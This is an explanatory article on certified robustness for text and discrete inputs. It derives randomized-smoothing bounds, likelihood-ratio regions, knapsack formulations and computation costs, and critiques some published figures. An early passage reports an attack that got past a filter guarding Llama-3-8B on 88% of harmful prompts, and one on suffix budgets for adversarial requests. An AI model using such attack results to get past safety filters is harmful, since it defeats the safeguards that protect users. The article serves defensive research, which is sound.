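# Certified robustness for text and other discrete inputs: how the bounds are derived and how tight they are

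## What a certificate for a text classifier guarantees

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or harmful or harmless request. Small changes in wording can change the label even when a reader sees no change in meaning. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning concerned with proving that this cannot happen. A certificate is a proof that, for a given text and a limit on how much an adversary may change it, the label stays the same for every text within the limit.

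Suppose a classifier sorts news reports into world, sports, business and science. A certificate for one report might guarantee that the label remains "sports" no matter which five words an adversary replaces or what replaces them. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, reported certificates of this strength for more than half of the texts they tested from AG News, a standard collection of short news items. The replacements can be misspellings, names, nonsense or words from another topic, not just synonyms.

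Surviving an attack guarantees much less than a certificate does. An attack is a search for a harmful change, and one search may fail where another would succeed, as Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked the chat model Llama-3-8B, protected by a filter that rejects odd-looking text. Their attack succeeded on 88% of harmful prompts, but on only 9.3% when it split text into tokens (the words or word pieces a model reads) slightly differently from the model. Someone who ran only the mismatched version would have concluded that the filter stops about nine in ten attacks.

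A missing certificate is also only weak evidence that a text is vulnerable, because most methods are conservative and may fail to certify a text that no adversary could exploit. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on the true robustness and certificates give a lower bound, and the gap between them can be large.

A useful certificate has to cover texts that were never run through the classifier, because checking every permitted text is infeasible for all but the smallest budgets. Suppose the text has n = 50 tokens and the vocabulary has |V| = 30,000. An adversary who changes exactly three tokens can choose the positions in 19,600 ways and the replacements in 29,999³ ways, which gives about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ texts. At a million classifications a second, checking them all would take about 17,000 years, and allowing a fourth change would multiply that time by about 350,000.

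### What the adversary may change

Every certificate holds for a budget, the set of altered versions x' of the input x that the adversary may choose from. The simplest budget limits the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which x and x' differ. "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" are at distance 2. Any token may replace any other, so changing "football" to "fo0tba1l" counts the same as changing it to "treaty". Both texts must have the same length. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) note in *CERT-ED* that a single inserted word voids such a certificate, and published attacks do insert words.

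Another budget uses synonym lists. The adversary may change any number of words, but may replace each one only with a synonym from its list. This seems closer to preserving meaning, but the defender has to know the lists in advance, and Zeng and colleagues object that no one can impose a synonym table on an attacker. Existing attacks use tables with up to 50 synonyms per word, or have a language model propose replacements during the attack. The lists also exclude typing errors.

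Edit distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn x into x'. An edit-distance budget covers every change that a Hamming budget of the same size covers, and more. The count depends on the choice of token. Huang and colleagues split the adversary's text at spaces, so a misspelt word is one edit, but tokens can also be single characters. Rearranging text can take many edits even though the reader may hardly notice. For example, moving a twelve-word sentence to the end of a text can take 24 edits, twelve deletions and twelve insertions.

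For attacks on language models, researchers often use a suffix budget, which lets the adversary append a fixed number of tokens to the original request but not change the request. This excludes rewording but still gives the adversary a lot of freedom. Chen and colleagues observe that 20 tokens are enough to add an instruction to refuse the request and explain why it is dangerous, and the resulting text is arguably no longer a harmful request.

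Certificates for smaller budgets also cannot be combined into a certificate for a large one. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that read a text and an image together, and shows that a certificate for each part does not, in general, protect against an adversary who changes both.

All of these budgets are defined by a token count or a list, and none of them measures meaning. A paraphrase that preserves the sense can replace nearly every word, which puts it far outside any budget that anyone can certify. Replacing a single word can also reverse the sense. If a classifier labels "I love this film" positive and has a valid certificate for one replaced word, then it provably labels "I hate this film" positive too, which is a mistake.

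Huang and colleagues certified a sentiment classifier on film reviews and a spam classifier on emails. Both sets of texts averaged about 230 words, but the median review was certified against two edits and the median email against six. The researchers note that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective, so part of the difference probably comes from the task rather than the method.

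### Voting over random copies

Most certificates for text do not apply to the classifier one starts with. They apply to a second classifier built from it, by a technique called randomized smoothing. The starting point is a base classifier f, which may be any model at all, and a smoothing distribution P(z|x), a rule for turning the input x into a randomly altered copy z. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often on such copies:

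g(x) = the label c for which P(f(z) = c) is largest, with z drawn from P(z|x).

Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with "I truly like this movie". They make five copies of the sentence, each with two of its five words masked at random. The classifier f labels three copies positive, one negative and one neutral, so the smoothed label is positive. Other kinds of noise can be used. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, replaces the masked words with words of similar meaning and defines g in the same way.

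The probability that f gives the certified label on random copies of the original x is p_A, and p_adv is the lowest value this probability can take when an adversary within the budget replaces x with x'. In practice, p_adv is usually a proven lower bound on that value. If p_adv exceeds one half, no other label can win the vote, and g is certified at x. This condition is stricter than necessary when there are more than two labels, since a label can then win with 40% of the vote. A safety filter may also use a threshold other than one half, if a smaller share of the copies is enough to raise an alarm.

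Voting limits the adversary because x and x' produce many of the same copies. Suppose the noise masks each token independently with probability β = 0.9, and the adversary has replaced five tokens. With probability 0.9⁵, about 0.59, the noise masks all five changed positions, leaving a copy that x would have produced with the same probability. f gives the same answers on those copies whatever the adversary wrote, so the adversary can influence only the other 41% of the vote. If p_A was 0.95, the original label keeps at least 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54 of the vote and still wins. This calculation holds for any f. Finding the worst f compatible with a given p_A has an exact solution for other kinds of noise too.

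The calculation above counts a masked copy as lost to the adversary if even one changed word remains visible. Papers on masking often give a more optimistic explanation. Zeng and colleagues, and later *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to document-ranking systems, argue that masking will seldom leave all the adversary's words visible, and that the few that remain are usually not enough to fool the model. This may well explain why masking holds up against actual attacks.

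The certified radius of a text is the largest number of changes r for which the proof holds. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test texts that g labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. It cannot rise as r grows. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually falls too, because f must classify heavily altered copies. On AG News, Zeng and colleagues measured 96.2% when they masked 40% of the words and 91.1% when they masked 90%. In practice p_A comes from a sample of N copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, commonly 95%.

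Zeng and colleagues' five-word result on AG News is a claim that certified accuracy at radius 5 is above 50%. Their bound includes a factor for how often f still gives the right label when a changed word stays visible. One reason to doubt this figure is that they estimate the factor by averaging over randomly chosen positions, whereas an adversary picks the positions that do the most damage.

The count also appears to be one too high. Their printed procedure starts at zero words, adds one each time the check succeeds, and returns the number at which it first fails. This would explain why they report a median of one certified word at 40% masking, which should be impossible. At that rate a changed word stays visible in 60% of the copies, so their bound leaves at most 40% of the vote, too little to certify any change. When Huang and colleagues ran the method again with masking rates of 80%,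 90% and 95%, they obtained medians of 2, 4 and 4 words, where the original article has 3, 5 and 5. Four words is the safer figure, and it is still a strong guarantee, because the median certificate in the re-run at 90% masking covers nearly 10²³ texts.

### From pixels to tokens

Randomized smoothing began with images. In 2019 Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to pixel values and used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record, to prove that small changes could not alter the vote. This gave the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their radius was smaller than it needed to be, and a second group soon improved it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that p_A alone can support.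 For two labels it is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Here R measures ordinary straight-line distance between images. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 the radius is about 1.16; a radius of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift a hundred pixels by a tenth of their range. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

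Gaussian noise has no direct counterpart for text, because a token's number is only its place in a list. Token 4,017 may be "goal" and token 4,018 "treaty", with no token between them. Models convert each token into a vector of real numbers, and noise can be added to those vectors, but the certificate would then cover only changes that move the vectors less than a certain distance. Replacing a single word can move a vector a long way. Noise for text therefore has to act on whole tokens, by masking, replacing or deleting them.

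Lee and colleagues derived a certificate for discrete inputs in the same year. Their noise keeps each coordinate unchanged with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen uniformly at random. They tested it on images and molecules, and methods for text followed from 2020. In the discrete case, the certified radius is a whole number of changed coordinates, and finding it requires a calculation over groups of noisy copies of the input instead of Cohen's short formula.

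Another method produces certificates without voting. It follows the set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer and computes an outer bound on each layer's possible outputs. These bounds tend to loosen with depth, and Zeng and colleagues judged the method hard to scale even to BERT, a language model from 2018.

### Three meanings of "tight"

Authors call a bound tight when it leaves no slack, but they do not always measure slack against the same thing. To see the difference, suppose a news report contains ten sports words. The base classifier f outputs "sports" whenever at least one of them is unmasked, and the noise masks each word with probability 0.5. The noise masks all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, so p_A is about 0.999.

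Suppose p_A is all we know about f. If the adversary replaces one word, the new word is visible in half of the copies, and f might return a different label on all of them. The original label is then guaranteed only 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 of the vote, just short of a majority, so the certified radius is zero. No proof from p_A alone could improve on this, because a classifier that changed its answer whenever the new word was visible could have the same p_A. Chen and colleagues call such a bound black-box tight. Cohen and colleagues prove the same property for Gaussian noise by constructing, for any change beyond their radius, a classifier whose majority prediction is altered by that change.

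Someone who can inspect f can certify more words. After r replacements, 10 − r sports words are left, and f still outputs "sports" with probability 1 − 0.5^(10−r), which stays above one half up to r = 8. A bound that is tight for this particular model therefore certifies eight words, while the black-box bound certifies none, though both are correct. Real networks are harder to inspect than this f, but Lee and colleagues used the known form of decision trees to prove larger radii for them.

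A human reader would set yet another limit on how many words can change before the report stops being about sports. If eight of its ten sports words were replaced with cooking terms, many readers would no longer call it a sports report, and a classifier that still did would be wrong. A bound that was tight in this sense would end where human readers change their label, and that point can't be determined from p_A or even from complete knowledge of f.

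## The tight bound from regions of equal likelihood ratio

Sampling random copies of x gives an estimate of p_A, the probability that the classifier gives the certified label c on such a copy. To derive a guarantee for untested inputs from this single number, Lee and colleagues consider the worst case. Among all classifiers that give c with probability p_A on random copies of x, they look for the one that gives c least often on random copies of the altered input x'.

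Let h be a candidate classifier, and let h(z) be the probability that it outputs c on the copy z. Most real classifiers are deterministic, so h(z) is either 0 or 1, but the problem also admits classifiers that decide some copies by chance. For a fixed x' the problem is

minimise Σ h(z) P(z|x')

subject to Σ h(z) P(z|x) = p_A and 0 ≤ h(z) ≤ 1,

where both sums run over all possible copies z. The minimum is p_adv for this x'.

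The minimum is a valid lower bound because the real base classifier f satisfies the constraint, by the definition of p_A, and is therefore one of the candidates. The minimum can't exceed the value for any candidate, so f gives c on copies of x' with probability at least p_adv. The argument uses no other fact about f, so it covers a network of any size, including one behind an interface that returns only labels. But the bound must also hold for strange classifiers that nobody would train, so it may be lower than f's actual probability of giving c.

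### From copies to regions

The problem has one unknown for every possible copy, which is 2⁵⁰ unknowns for an input of just 50 bits. Most are redundant, because the likelihood ratio P(z|x)/P(z|x') determines how useful a copy is to the worst classifier, and many copies share the same ratio. Lee and colleagues group copies with the same ratio into a single region.

One unknown per region is enough because every candidate h has an equivalent that is constant on each region. If the ratio is η throughout a region, we can replace the values of h there with their average, weighted by P(z|x). The region's contribution to the first sum in the constraint stays the same because that sum uses the same weights. Its contribution on x' also stays the same, because P(z|x') equals P(z|x)/η throughout the region, so the weights differ only by a constant factor.

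Write a_i for the probability that a copy of x falls in region i, b_i for the probability that a copy of x' does, and η_i = a_i/b_i for the ratio. The problem becomes a linear program, in the form that Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give it:

minimise Σ h_i b_i

subject to Σ h_i a_i = p_A and 0 ≤ h_i ≤ 1.

Linear programs usually call for a general solver, but this one has only a single equality constraint, and a greedy rule solves it. Outputting c throughout region i adds a_i to the probability on x and b_i to the probability on x'. Each unit gained on x therefore adds 1/η_i on x'. The worst classifier needs a total of p_A on x and should add as little as possible on x', so it starts with the highest ratio. Number the regions so that η_1 ≥ η_2 ≥ … and set h_i = 1 for one region after another until the next would take the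 total past p_A. In that region, number H, output c with just enough probability to reach p_A exactly, and output c nowhere in the regions after it. The result is

p_adv = (b_1 + … + b_(H−1)) + (p_A − a_1 − … − a_(H−1)) / η_H.

An exchange argument proves that no candidate does better than the greedy solution. If a candidate satisfies the constraint but breaks the greedy order, there are two regions i and j with η_i > η_j such that it does not always output c in region i but sometimes does in region j. Moving a small amount ε of probability, measured on x, from region j to region i keeps the total on x at p_A but changes the total on x' by ε/η_i − ε/η_j. This change is negative, so the candidate was not the minimum. Any minimum must therefore follow the greedy order, and how probability is divided among regions with equal ratios does not affect the total on x'.

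Lee and colleagues make all the exchanges at once in their proof. Let Δ_i be the greedy solution's probability on x in region i minus the other candidate's. Δ_i is never negative before region H and never positive after it, and the Δ_i sum to zero because both solutions total p_A. The greedy solution's total on x' minus the candidate's is Σ Δ_i/η_i. Replacing every η_i with η_H cannot decrease this sum, and makes it zero because the Δ_i sum to zero. The greedy total on x' is therefore at most the candidate's.

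### A worked example with bits

Let x be a string of bits, let the noise flip each bit independently with probability 0.2, and let p_A = 0.9. The adversary changes r bits of x to produce x'. The two strings agree at every other position, so the noise produces each value there with the same probability from either input, and those factors cancel in the likelihood ratio. The region a noisy copy belongs to therefore depends only on its bits at the r changed positions.

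| r | Bits of the copy at the changed positions | Probability from x | Probability from x' | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same as x | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 1 | same as x' | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1/4 |
| 2 | both same as x | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 2 | one same as x, one same as x' | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 2 | both same as x' | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

For r = 1, the worst classifier first outputs c on every copy whose changed bit still has the value from x. These copies contribute 0.80 of the required 0.90 probability on x, but only 0.20 on x'. The remaining 0.10 has to come from the region with ratio 1/4, where the probability is four times as large on x', so it adds 0.40. The total is p_adv = 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. Even the worst classifier keeps a majority for c on x', so the bound certifies the label against any single flipped bit.

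For r = 2, the first region supplies 0.64 on x and adds 0.04 on x'. The remaining 0.26 fits inside the region with ratio 1, where each unit on x adds one unit on x'. The total is 0.04 + 0.26 = 0.30, so the bound certifies nothing. The classifier that gives this total depends on only two bits. It outputs c always when both match x, about 81% of the time when one does, and never when neither does.

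The same calculation can be reversed to find the smallest p_A that certifies each radius. If q of the r changed bits flip, the likelihood ratio is 4^(r−2q), and a binomial distribution gives the region probabilities, as Bojchevski and colleagues show. Certifying one changed bit requires p_A above 0.875, and certifying two requires p_A above 0.969, so a 90% vote is well below the threshold for two.

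These thresholds account for an oddity in Lee and colleagues' results. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with each pixel reduced to black or white, and used exactly this noise. For each radius, the table lists the certified accuracy they measured and the p_A required.

| Changed pixels r | p_A must exceed | Certified accuracy of the digit network |
|---|---|---|
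| 1 | 0.8750 | 92.1% |
| 2 | 0.9688 | 77.4% |
| 3 | 0.9922 | 53.9% |
| 4 | 0.9928 | 52.4% |
| 5 | 0.9970 | 35.7% |
| 6 | 0.9990 | 20.2% |
| 7 | 0.9997 | 9.7% |

Certified accuracy hardly falls between three and four changed pixels, then drops by almost 17 points at five. The thresholds for three and four are nearly equal, so almost every image that meets one also meets the other. The plateau therefore comes from the arithmetic of the regions and isn't evidence of anything special in how the network handles a fourth changed pixel.

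The bound is much weaker for text than for bits. Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, and the noise replaces each token with probability 0.2 by another drawn evenly from the vocabulary. If x' differs from x in one token, a noisy copy of x keeps the original token at that position with probability 0.8, but a noisy copy of x' has that token there with probability of about 0.000007. Nearly all the other copies of x have some third token there, which both inputs produce equally often. With p_A = 0.9, the worst classifier assigns class A to all the copies with x's original token, which account for 0.8 of p_A but add almost nothing to p_adv. The remaining 0.1 comes from copies with a third token and adds equally to both, so p_adv is about 0.10, compared with 0.60 for bits. Text therefore needs much heavier noise than 20%.

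### The worst classifier as a statistical test

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 with what is now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which is about choosing between two explanations of the same data. Here the data are one random copy z, and the explanations are that it came from x or from x'. A test is a rule for deciding when to reject x, and the user fixes how often it may reject x when z did come from x. The lemma identifies the test that, at this error rate, most often rejects x when z came from x'. That test rejects x where the likelihood ratio is lowest.

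If outputting c counts as accepting x, the worst-case classifier is the most powerful test for telling x' from x. It rejects x wrongly with probability 1 − p_A when the sample comes from x, and correctly with probability 1 − p_adv when the sample comes from x'. In the example, a test that wrongly rejects x 10% of the time can detect x' at most 40% of the time with one changed bit and at most 70% with two. With two labels, the certificate therefore holds exactly when every test with error rate 1 − p_A detects x' less than half the time.

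This also explains why the problem allows classifiers that decide at random. With continuous noise, a test can usually reach any error rate by adjusting its threshold. But the likelihood ratio takes only a few values when the noise is discrete, so moving the threshold past one of them adds a whole region. To reach exactly 10%, the test has to randomly accept some copies in the boundary region and reject the others. Lee and colleagues cite K. D. Tocher, who extended the theory to discrete data this way in 1950.

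### Why nobody has to search over x'

A certificate has to hold for every x' in the budget, not just one. With the noise used above, every x' at the same Hamming distance from x gives the same bound, because the noise works the same way at every position and is equally likely to pick any replacement value. If x' and x'' each differ from x in r positions, reordering the positions and renaming the values turns the pair (x, x') into the pair (x, x''). This matches every noisy copy with one of the same probability, so the regions have the same probabilities and the same ratios. In the bit example, changing any two bits, whether 1 and 2 or 3 and 17, gives regions with probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. Lee and colleagues therefore compute the bound only once per distance, using a string of zeros and the same string with its first r entries changed to ones.

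Chen and colleagues describe the same fact in terms of the classifiers. If some h is worst against x', then renaming its inputs gives another classifier that is exactly as bad against x''. Minimising over all classifiers therefore gives the same result for both, so there is no need to minimise over directions as well. But the worst classifier differs from one x' to the next. The one that is worst against changes to bits 1 and 2 ignores every other bit, so it still outputs c with probability 0.9 if the adversary changes bits 3 and 17 instead. The bound allows a different worst classifier at each x', even though the real f is the same classifier at every x'.

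A bound for exactly r changes also holds for fewer changes. If x' has r − 1 changes and the adversary changes one more position, the classifier that is worst against x' still outputs c with the same probability, because it does not depend on that position. It therefore remains a candidate in the minimization for r changes, so the minimum for r changes can't be higher than the minimum for r − 1.

The symmetry fails when the noise treats values or positions differently. Bojchevski and colleagues flip ones and zeros with different probabilities because they work with graphs, which they encode as long strings of bits where each of the few ones stands for a link. Flipping every bit with the same probability would add many more random links than there are real ones. On one citation network with 2,810 nodes, a flip probability of 1% would add about 28 random links per node, while the real average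 is six. With different flip probabilities, the region probabilities depend on how many of the r changes delete ones and how many add them, so a certificate for r changes has to check only the r + 1 possible splits. Noise that draws replacements from synonym lists of different lengths also breaks the symmetry, because the bound can then depend on which words the adversary replaces.

### Why p_A alone supports no better bound

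The bound is black-box tight because the greedy solution is itself a classifier. It outputs c with probability exactly p_A on copies of x and exactly p_adv on copies of x'. Someone who knows only p_A can't rule out that f is this classifier, so no valid method can derive a higher lower bound from p_A alone, since that bound would be false for this classifier.

In the example with two changed bits, the constructed classifier gives c only 30% of the vote on x'. If there are two labels, the other label gets 70% and the smoothed classifier changes its answer, so refusing to certify is correct given what is known.

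With more than two labels, the worst-case classifier returns the same rival label whenever it doesn't return c. Knowing how the remaining votes divide on x can rule this classifier out. Suppose there are ten labels and the 0.10 of votes that don't go to c are spread evenly, so that each rival has about 0.011 on copies of x. A rival gains most on x' if all its copies lie in the region with ratio 1/16, which raises its share to 0.011 × 16, or about 0.18. The label c keeps at least 0.30, so it still wins after two changed bits, although the bound from p_A alone certifies only one.

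This requires an upper limit on every rival's share as well as a lower limit on p_A, and all these limits must hold at once. Lee and colleagues considered that statistically difficult and used the one-half condition instead. Bojchevski and colleagues computed all the limits, widening each confidence interval to account for the number of labels, and got better certificates in most of their cases.

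Tightness also depends on what the candidate classifiers receive as input. Lee and colleagues show this by producing the same bit flips another way, adding Gaussian noise to each bit and rounding the result to 0 or 1. A standard deviation of about 0.59 gives a flip probability of 0.2. The formula of Cohen and colleagues still applies, because the rounding can be treated as the classifier's first step. But when p_A = 0.9 and one bit changes, their formula gives p_adv of about 0.34, while the region bound gives 0.60.

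Both numbers are tight, but for different sets of classifiers. The Gaussian formula allows for classifiers that respond to the exact noisy value of each bit, whereas the region bound covers only those that receive the rounded bits. This smaller set has a better worst case. On the same digit network, the average certified radius was 3.46 pixels with the region bound and 1.80 with the Gaussian formula.

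### The knapsack reading

Chen and colleagues recast the problem as a knapsack problem. Each item is a copy z with weight P(z|x) and value P(z|x'), and the knapsack has capacity p_A. The aim is to fill the knapsack exactly with the least total value, whereas the usual aim is to pack the most value without exceeding the capacity. In the fractional version, one may pack part of an item, which corresponds to a classifier that outputs c on z with a probability between 0 and 1. The standard solution packs items in order of value per unit of weight, here starting with the lowest, which is the greedy rule again. This always fills the knapsack exactly, so it satisfies the equality constraint.

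The answer is the same as Lee and colleagues', as it must be for two bounds that are both tight for the same set of classifiers. The knapsack reading makes it easier to see that the method works for any smoothing distribution whose likelihood ratios one can calculate. Masking is the simplest case. The worst classifier first outputs c on the copies of x that leave a changed word visible, which adds 1 − β^r on x and nothing on x'. The remaining copies are equally likely from both inputs, so

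p_adv = p_A − (1 − β^r),

or zero if this is negative. The earlier masking example used the same subtraction, which looked crude but was already the tight bound.

For Gaussian noise there are infinitely many ratios. Points with the same ratio lie on a plane at right angles to the line from x to x', and the ratio falls steadily as the plane moves towards x'. The greedy rule fills everything on the near side of one such plane, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary. To collect p_A on x, the boundary must lie σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x in the direction of x'. If x' is at distance d, Chen and colleagues obtain

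p_adv = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

This exceeds one half as long as d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius that Cohen and colleagues found.

### What the 0-1 version gains

Most base classifiers are deterministic, so Chen and colleagues restrict the candidates to those with h(z) equal to 0 or 1. This makes the items indivisible and the problem a 0-1 knapsack problem. The greedy rule may no longer fill the knapsack exactly, so they use dynamic programming. Their algorithm goes through the copies one at a time and keeps a table of the best result for each total weight reached so far. For each new copy, it compares the best results with and without that copy.

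The table has to be read at a total weight of exactly p_A. The appendix describes taking the best entry at any weight up to p_A, but this must be a mistake. Adding a copy can only raise the total on x', so the best entry would always be the empty knapsack, which gives p_adv = 0 and no certificate.

The 0-1 bound is never lower than the fractional one, since every classifier with values 0 and 1 is also a candidate in the fractional problem. Chen and colleagues call the 0-1 bound strictly better, but the two are equal whenever the greedy rule reaches p_A without splitting a copy.

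The difference can be large on a very short input. Suppose the whole input is one bit, again flipped with probability 0.2. The two possible copies have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so a deterministic classifier's p_A can only be 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. If p_A is known to be at least 0.9, it must be 1. The classifier then outputs c on both copies, so p_adv is 1, while the fractional bound gives 0.60. If the input is two bits and the adversary changes both, the lowest possible p_A above 0.9 is 0.96. The 0-1 bound is then 0.36, while the fractional bound is 0.30.

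On inputs of realistic length, assuming that the classifier is deterministic barely improves the bound. The boundary region contains many separate copies, and a deterministic classifier can output c on some of them and another label on the rest, so the fractional solution needs to split at most one copy. In practice, sampling gives only a lower limit on p_A. Running the greedy rule up to that limit and including the last copy whole gives a deterministic classifier whose p_A is above the limit by less than the probability of that copy under x, so the sample cannot rule it out. Its probability of outputting c on x' exceeds the fractional bound by less than the probability of the last copy under x', so no certificate for deterministic classifiers can improve on the fractional bound by more than this.

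For 50 bits, two of them changed, and a lower limit of 0.9, the greedy rule stops in the region with ratio 1. No copy there has a probability above 0.2 × 0.8⁴⁹, or about 0.0000036, so the 0-1 bound lies between 0.300000 and 0.300004. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the possible gain is below 10⁻⁷⁶. Heavy masking allows a slightly larger gain because the completely masked copy is relatively common. At β = 0.9, that copy has probability 0.005 for a text of 50 words, which would limit the gain to half a percentage point. For 230 words, its probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

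Sampling uncertainty is much larger than that. Lee and colleagues drew 100,000 copies per input and used a confidence level of 99.9%. If 90% of the copies get the label c, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.897. The bound for two changed bits falls by the same 0.003, hundreds of times more than the 0-1 version could recover on 50 bits. Using the lower limit is safe because p_adv never falls as p_A rises, but the 0-1 problem assumes an exact total weight, which a lower limit doesn't provide.

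Knowing p_A exactly would not make the 0-1 version much more useful either. For an arbitrary classifier with bit-flip noise, computing p_A exactly generally means running f on every possible copy of x. These are also all the possible copies of x', so weighting the same outputs by P(z|x') gives the true vote on x' without a bound. Some models allow p_A to be computed exactly without listing the copies. For Lee and colleagues' decision trees, which are restricted to use each input bit at most once, a recursion through the tree computes p_A, but a similar recursion also finds the true worst x'. The 0-1 version is therefore mainly useful for inputs so short that single copies have noticeable probability.

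## What the region bound costs to compute

The greedy rule takes one step per region, so it finishes almost at once when the regions are few and their probabilities are known. Finding the regions takes most of the time. Lee and colleagues needed about four days of computing for each radius and noise level on ImageNet photographs. A year later Bojchevski and colleagues obtained the same certificate in 2.5 milliseconds, because most of the original calculation cancels.

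### Counting over the whole input

Lee and colleagues sort the copies by two counts. For each copy z, u is the number of positions in the whole input where z differs from x, and v is the number where it differs from x'. Each position stays unchanged with probability 1 − β and all replacements are equally likely, so the two counts determine both probabilities:

P(z|x) = (1 − β)^(n−u) · (β/(|V| − 1))^u

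P(z|x') = (1 − β)^(n−v) · (β/(|V| − 1))^v.

All copies in region (u, v) are equally likely to come from x, so we can compute the region's probability by counting the copies in it and multiplying by the probability of a single copy.

To count the copies, suppose the noise has altered i of the n − r positions that x and x' share, and has put a third value, found in neither input, at j of the r changed positions. Then u − i − j changed positions must hold the adversary's value and v − i − j the original one. These numbers have to add up to r, which fixes j at u + v − 2i − r. For each i, the number of copies is

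[(n−r)! / (i! (n−r−i)!)] (|V|−1)^i × [r! / ((u−i−j)! (v−i−j)! j!)] (|V|−2)^j,

and the size of the region is the sum over all possible i.

Both counts run from 0 to n, so there are at most (n+1)² regions. Each region's size is a sum of up to n terms, so the total cost is cubic in n. These are the published figures, but they overestimate the cost when the radius r is small. Since x and x' differ in r positions, u and v can't differ by more than r, so at most (2r+1)(n+1) regions contain any copies. Each sum also has at most r/2 + 1 terms.

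For a digit image, which has 784 positions, the computation took less than a second for each radius and noise level. For an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 colour values, the general limit is almost 23 billion regions, while the limit for seven changed values is about 2.3 million. Even so, five noise levels at seven radii would take 140 days of computing, although the runs are independent and can go in parallel.

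### Why the arithmetic had to be exact

Much of the four days probably goes to arithmetic on extremely small and extremely large numbers. With 80% noise on a photograph, the probability of any one copy in which every value has changed has more than 376,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. The number of such copies has more than 362,000 digits. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that used it would round the probability to zero and drop the region from the calculation.

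Lee and colleagues avoid this by working in whole numbers. They set the noise level to a whole percentage and multiply every probability by a common denominator. For the photograph, keeping a value gets a weight of 5,100 and each of the 255 possible replacements gets 80, out of a total of 25,500. Over all positions the denominator has about 663,000 digits, which Python's integers can hold without rounding. The program rounds only at the end, to 20 decimal places, and it rounds the required p_A upwards, so rounding can't create a false certificate, though it can withhold a valid one.

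Logarithms would also keep the numbers within range and would be much faster, but they introduce rounding errors. The logarithm of the largest counts is around 834,000, and double-precision numbers of that size are about 10⁻¹⁰ apart. A rounding error of that size in the logarithm becomes a relative error of the same size in the probability, and the program adds up errors from hundreds of thousands of regions. Lee and colleagues call the accumulated error uncontrollable. In practice it would rarely change a decision, since the sampling error in p_A is far larger. But a proof needs a limit on the total error and on its direction, because if the computed requirement came out slightly too low, the program would certify some inputs that the theorem does not cover.

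### Only the changed positions matter

When the noise acts on each position independently, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per position, and the factor is 1 wherever x and x' agree. The worked example with bits relied on this cancellation.

The region probabilities also depend only on the r changed positions. A region is defined by what the copy contains at those positions, with anything allowed at the shared ones. Its probability is therefore a sum over all possible contents of the shared positions. The probabilities of those contents add up to 1, so they contribute only a factor of 1.

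For bits this leaves r + 1 regions, one for each number q of changed positions that the noise flips. The probability of region q on copies of x is binomial,

[r! / (q! (r−q)!)] β^q (1 − β)^(r−q),

and its likelihood ratio is ((1 − β)/β)^(r−2q). If β is below one half, the ratio falls as q rises, so the greedy rule can visit the regions in order without sorting them.

The larger partition gives the same bound because it only splits these regions into pieces with the same likelihood ratio. The ratio depends only on v − u, so a region with u = 10 and v = 12 has the same ratio as one with u = 500 and v = 502. Merging regions with equal ratios leaves the greedy total unchanged. Bojchevski and colleagues report that the smaller partition gives the same certified accuracy on ImageNet at the four radii they list and is about 140 million times faster to compute.

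For text, the newer method does not depend on input length, whereas the older one had to be rerun for every length even though the answer was the same. Each run would probably have been quick enough, since a 230-word review has fewer positions than a digit image. The newer method helps much more with graphs. Representing the links among 2,810 nodes takes 7.9 million bits, and the older partition could have about 6 × 10¹³ regions. For five changed links, the new partition has six regions, so it is easy to compute with exact fractions.

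### Three outcomes for a changed token

With more than two possible values, the noise at a changed position can keep the original token, turn it into the adversary's token, or turn it into some third token. Bojchevski and colleagues can group all third tokens together because each is as likely from x as from x'. The numbers below are for 256 values with 80% noise, as on ImageNet.

| Token in the copy | Probability from x | Probability from x' | Likelihood ratio |
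|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1 − β = 0.2 | β/(\|V\|−1) = 0.00314 | 63.75 |
| adversary's | β/(\|V\|−1) = 0.00314 | 1 − β = 0.2 | 1/63.75 |
| any third token | β(\|V\|−2)/(\|V\|−1) = 0.79686 | 0.79686 | 1 |

Suppose the copy has the original token at k of the r changed positions, the adversary's token at a of them, and some other token at the rest. Each original token multiplies the ratio by 63.75 and each adversary's token divides it by 63.75, so the ratio is 63.75^(k−a). The difference k − a can be any whole number from −r to r, which gives 2r + 1 regions regardless of vocabulary size.

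The probability of one combination of k, a and s on copies of x is multinomial:

[r! / (k! a! s!)] (1−β)^k (β/(|V|−1))^a (β(|V|−2)/(|V|−1))^s.

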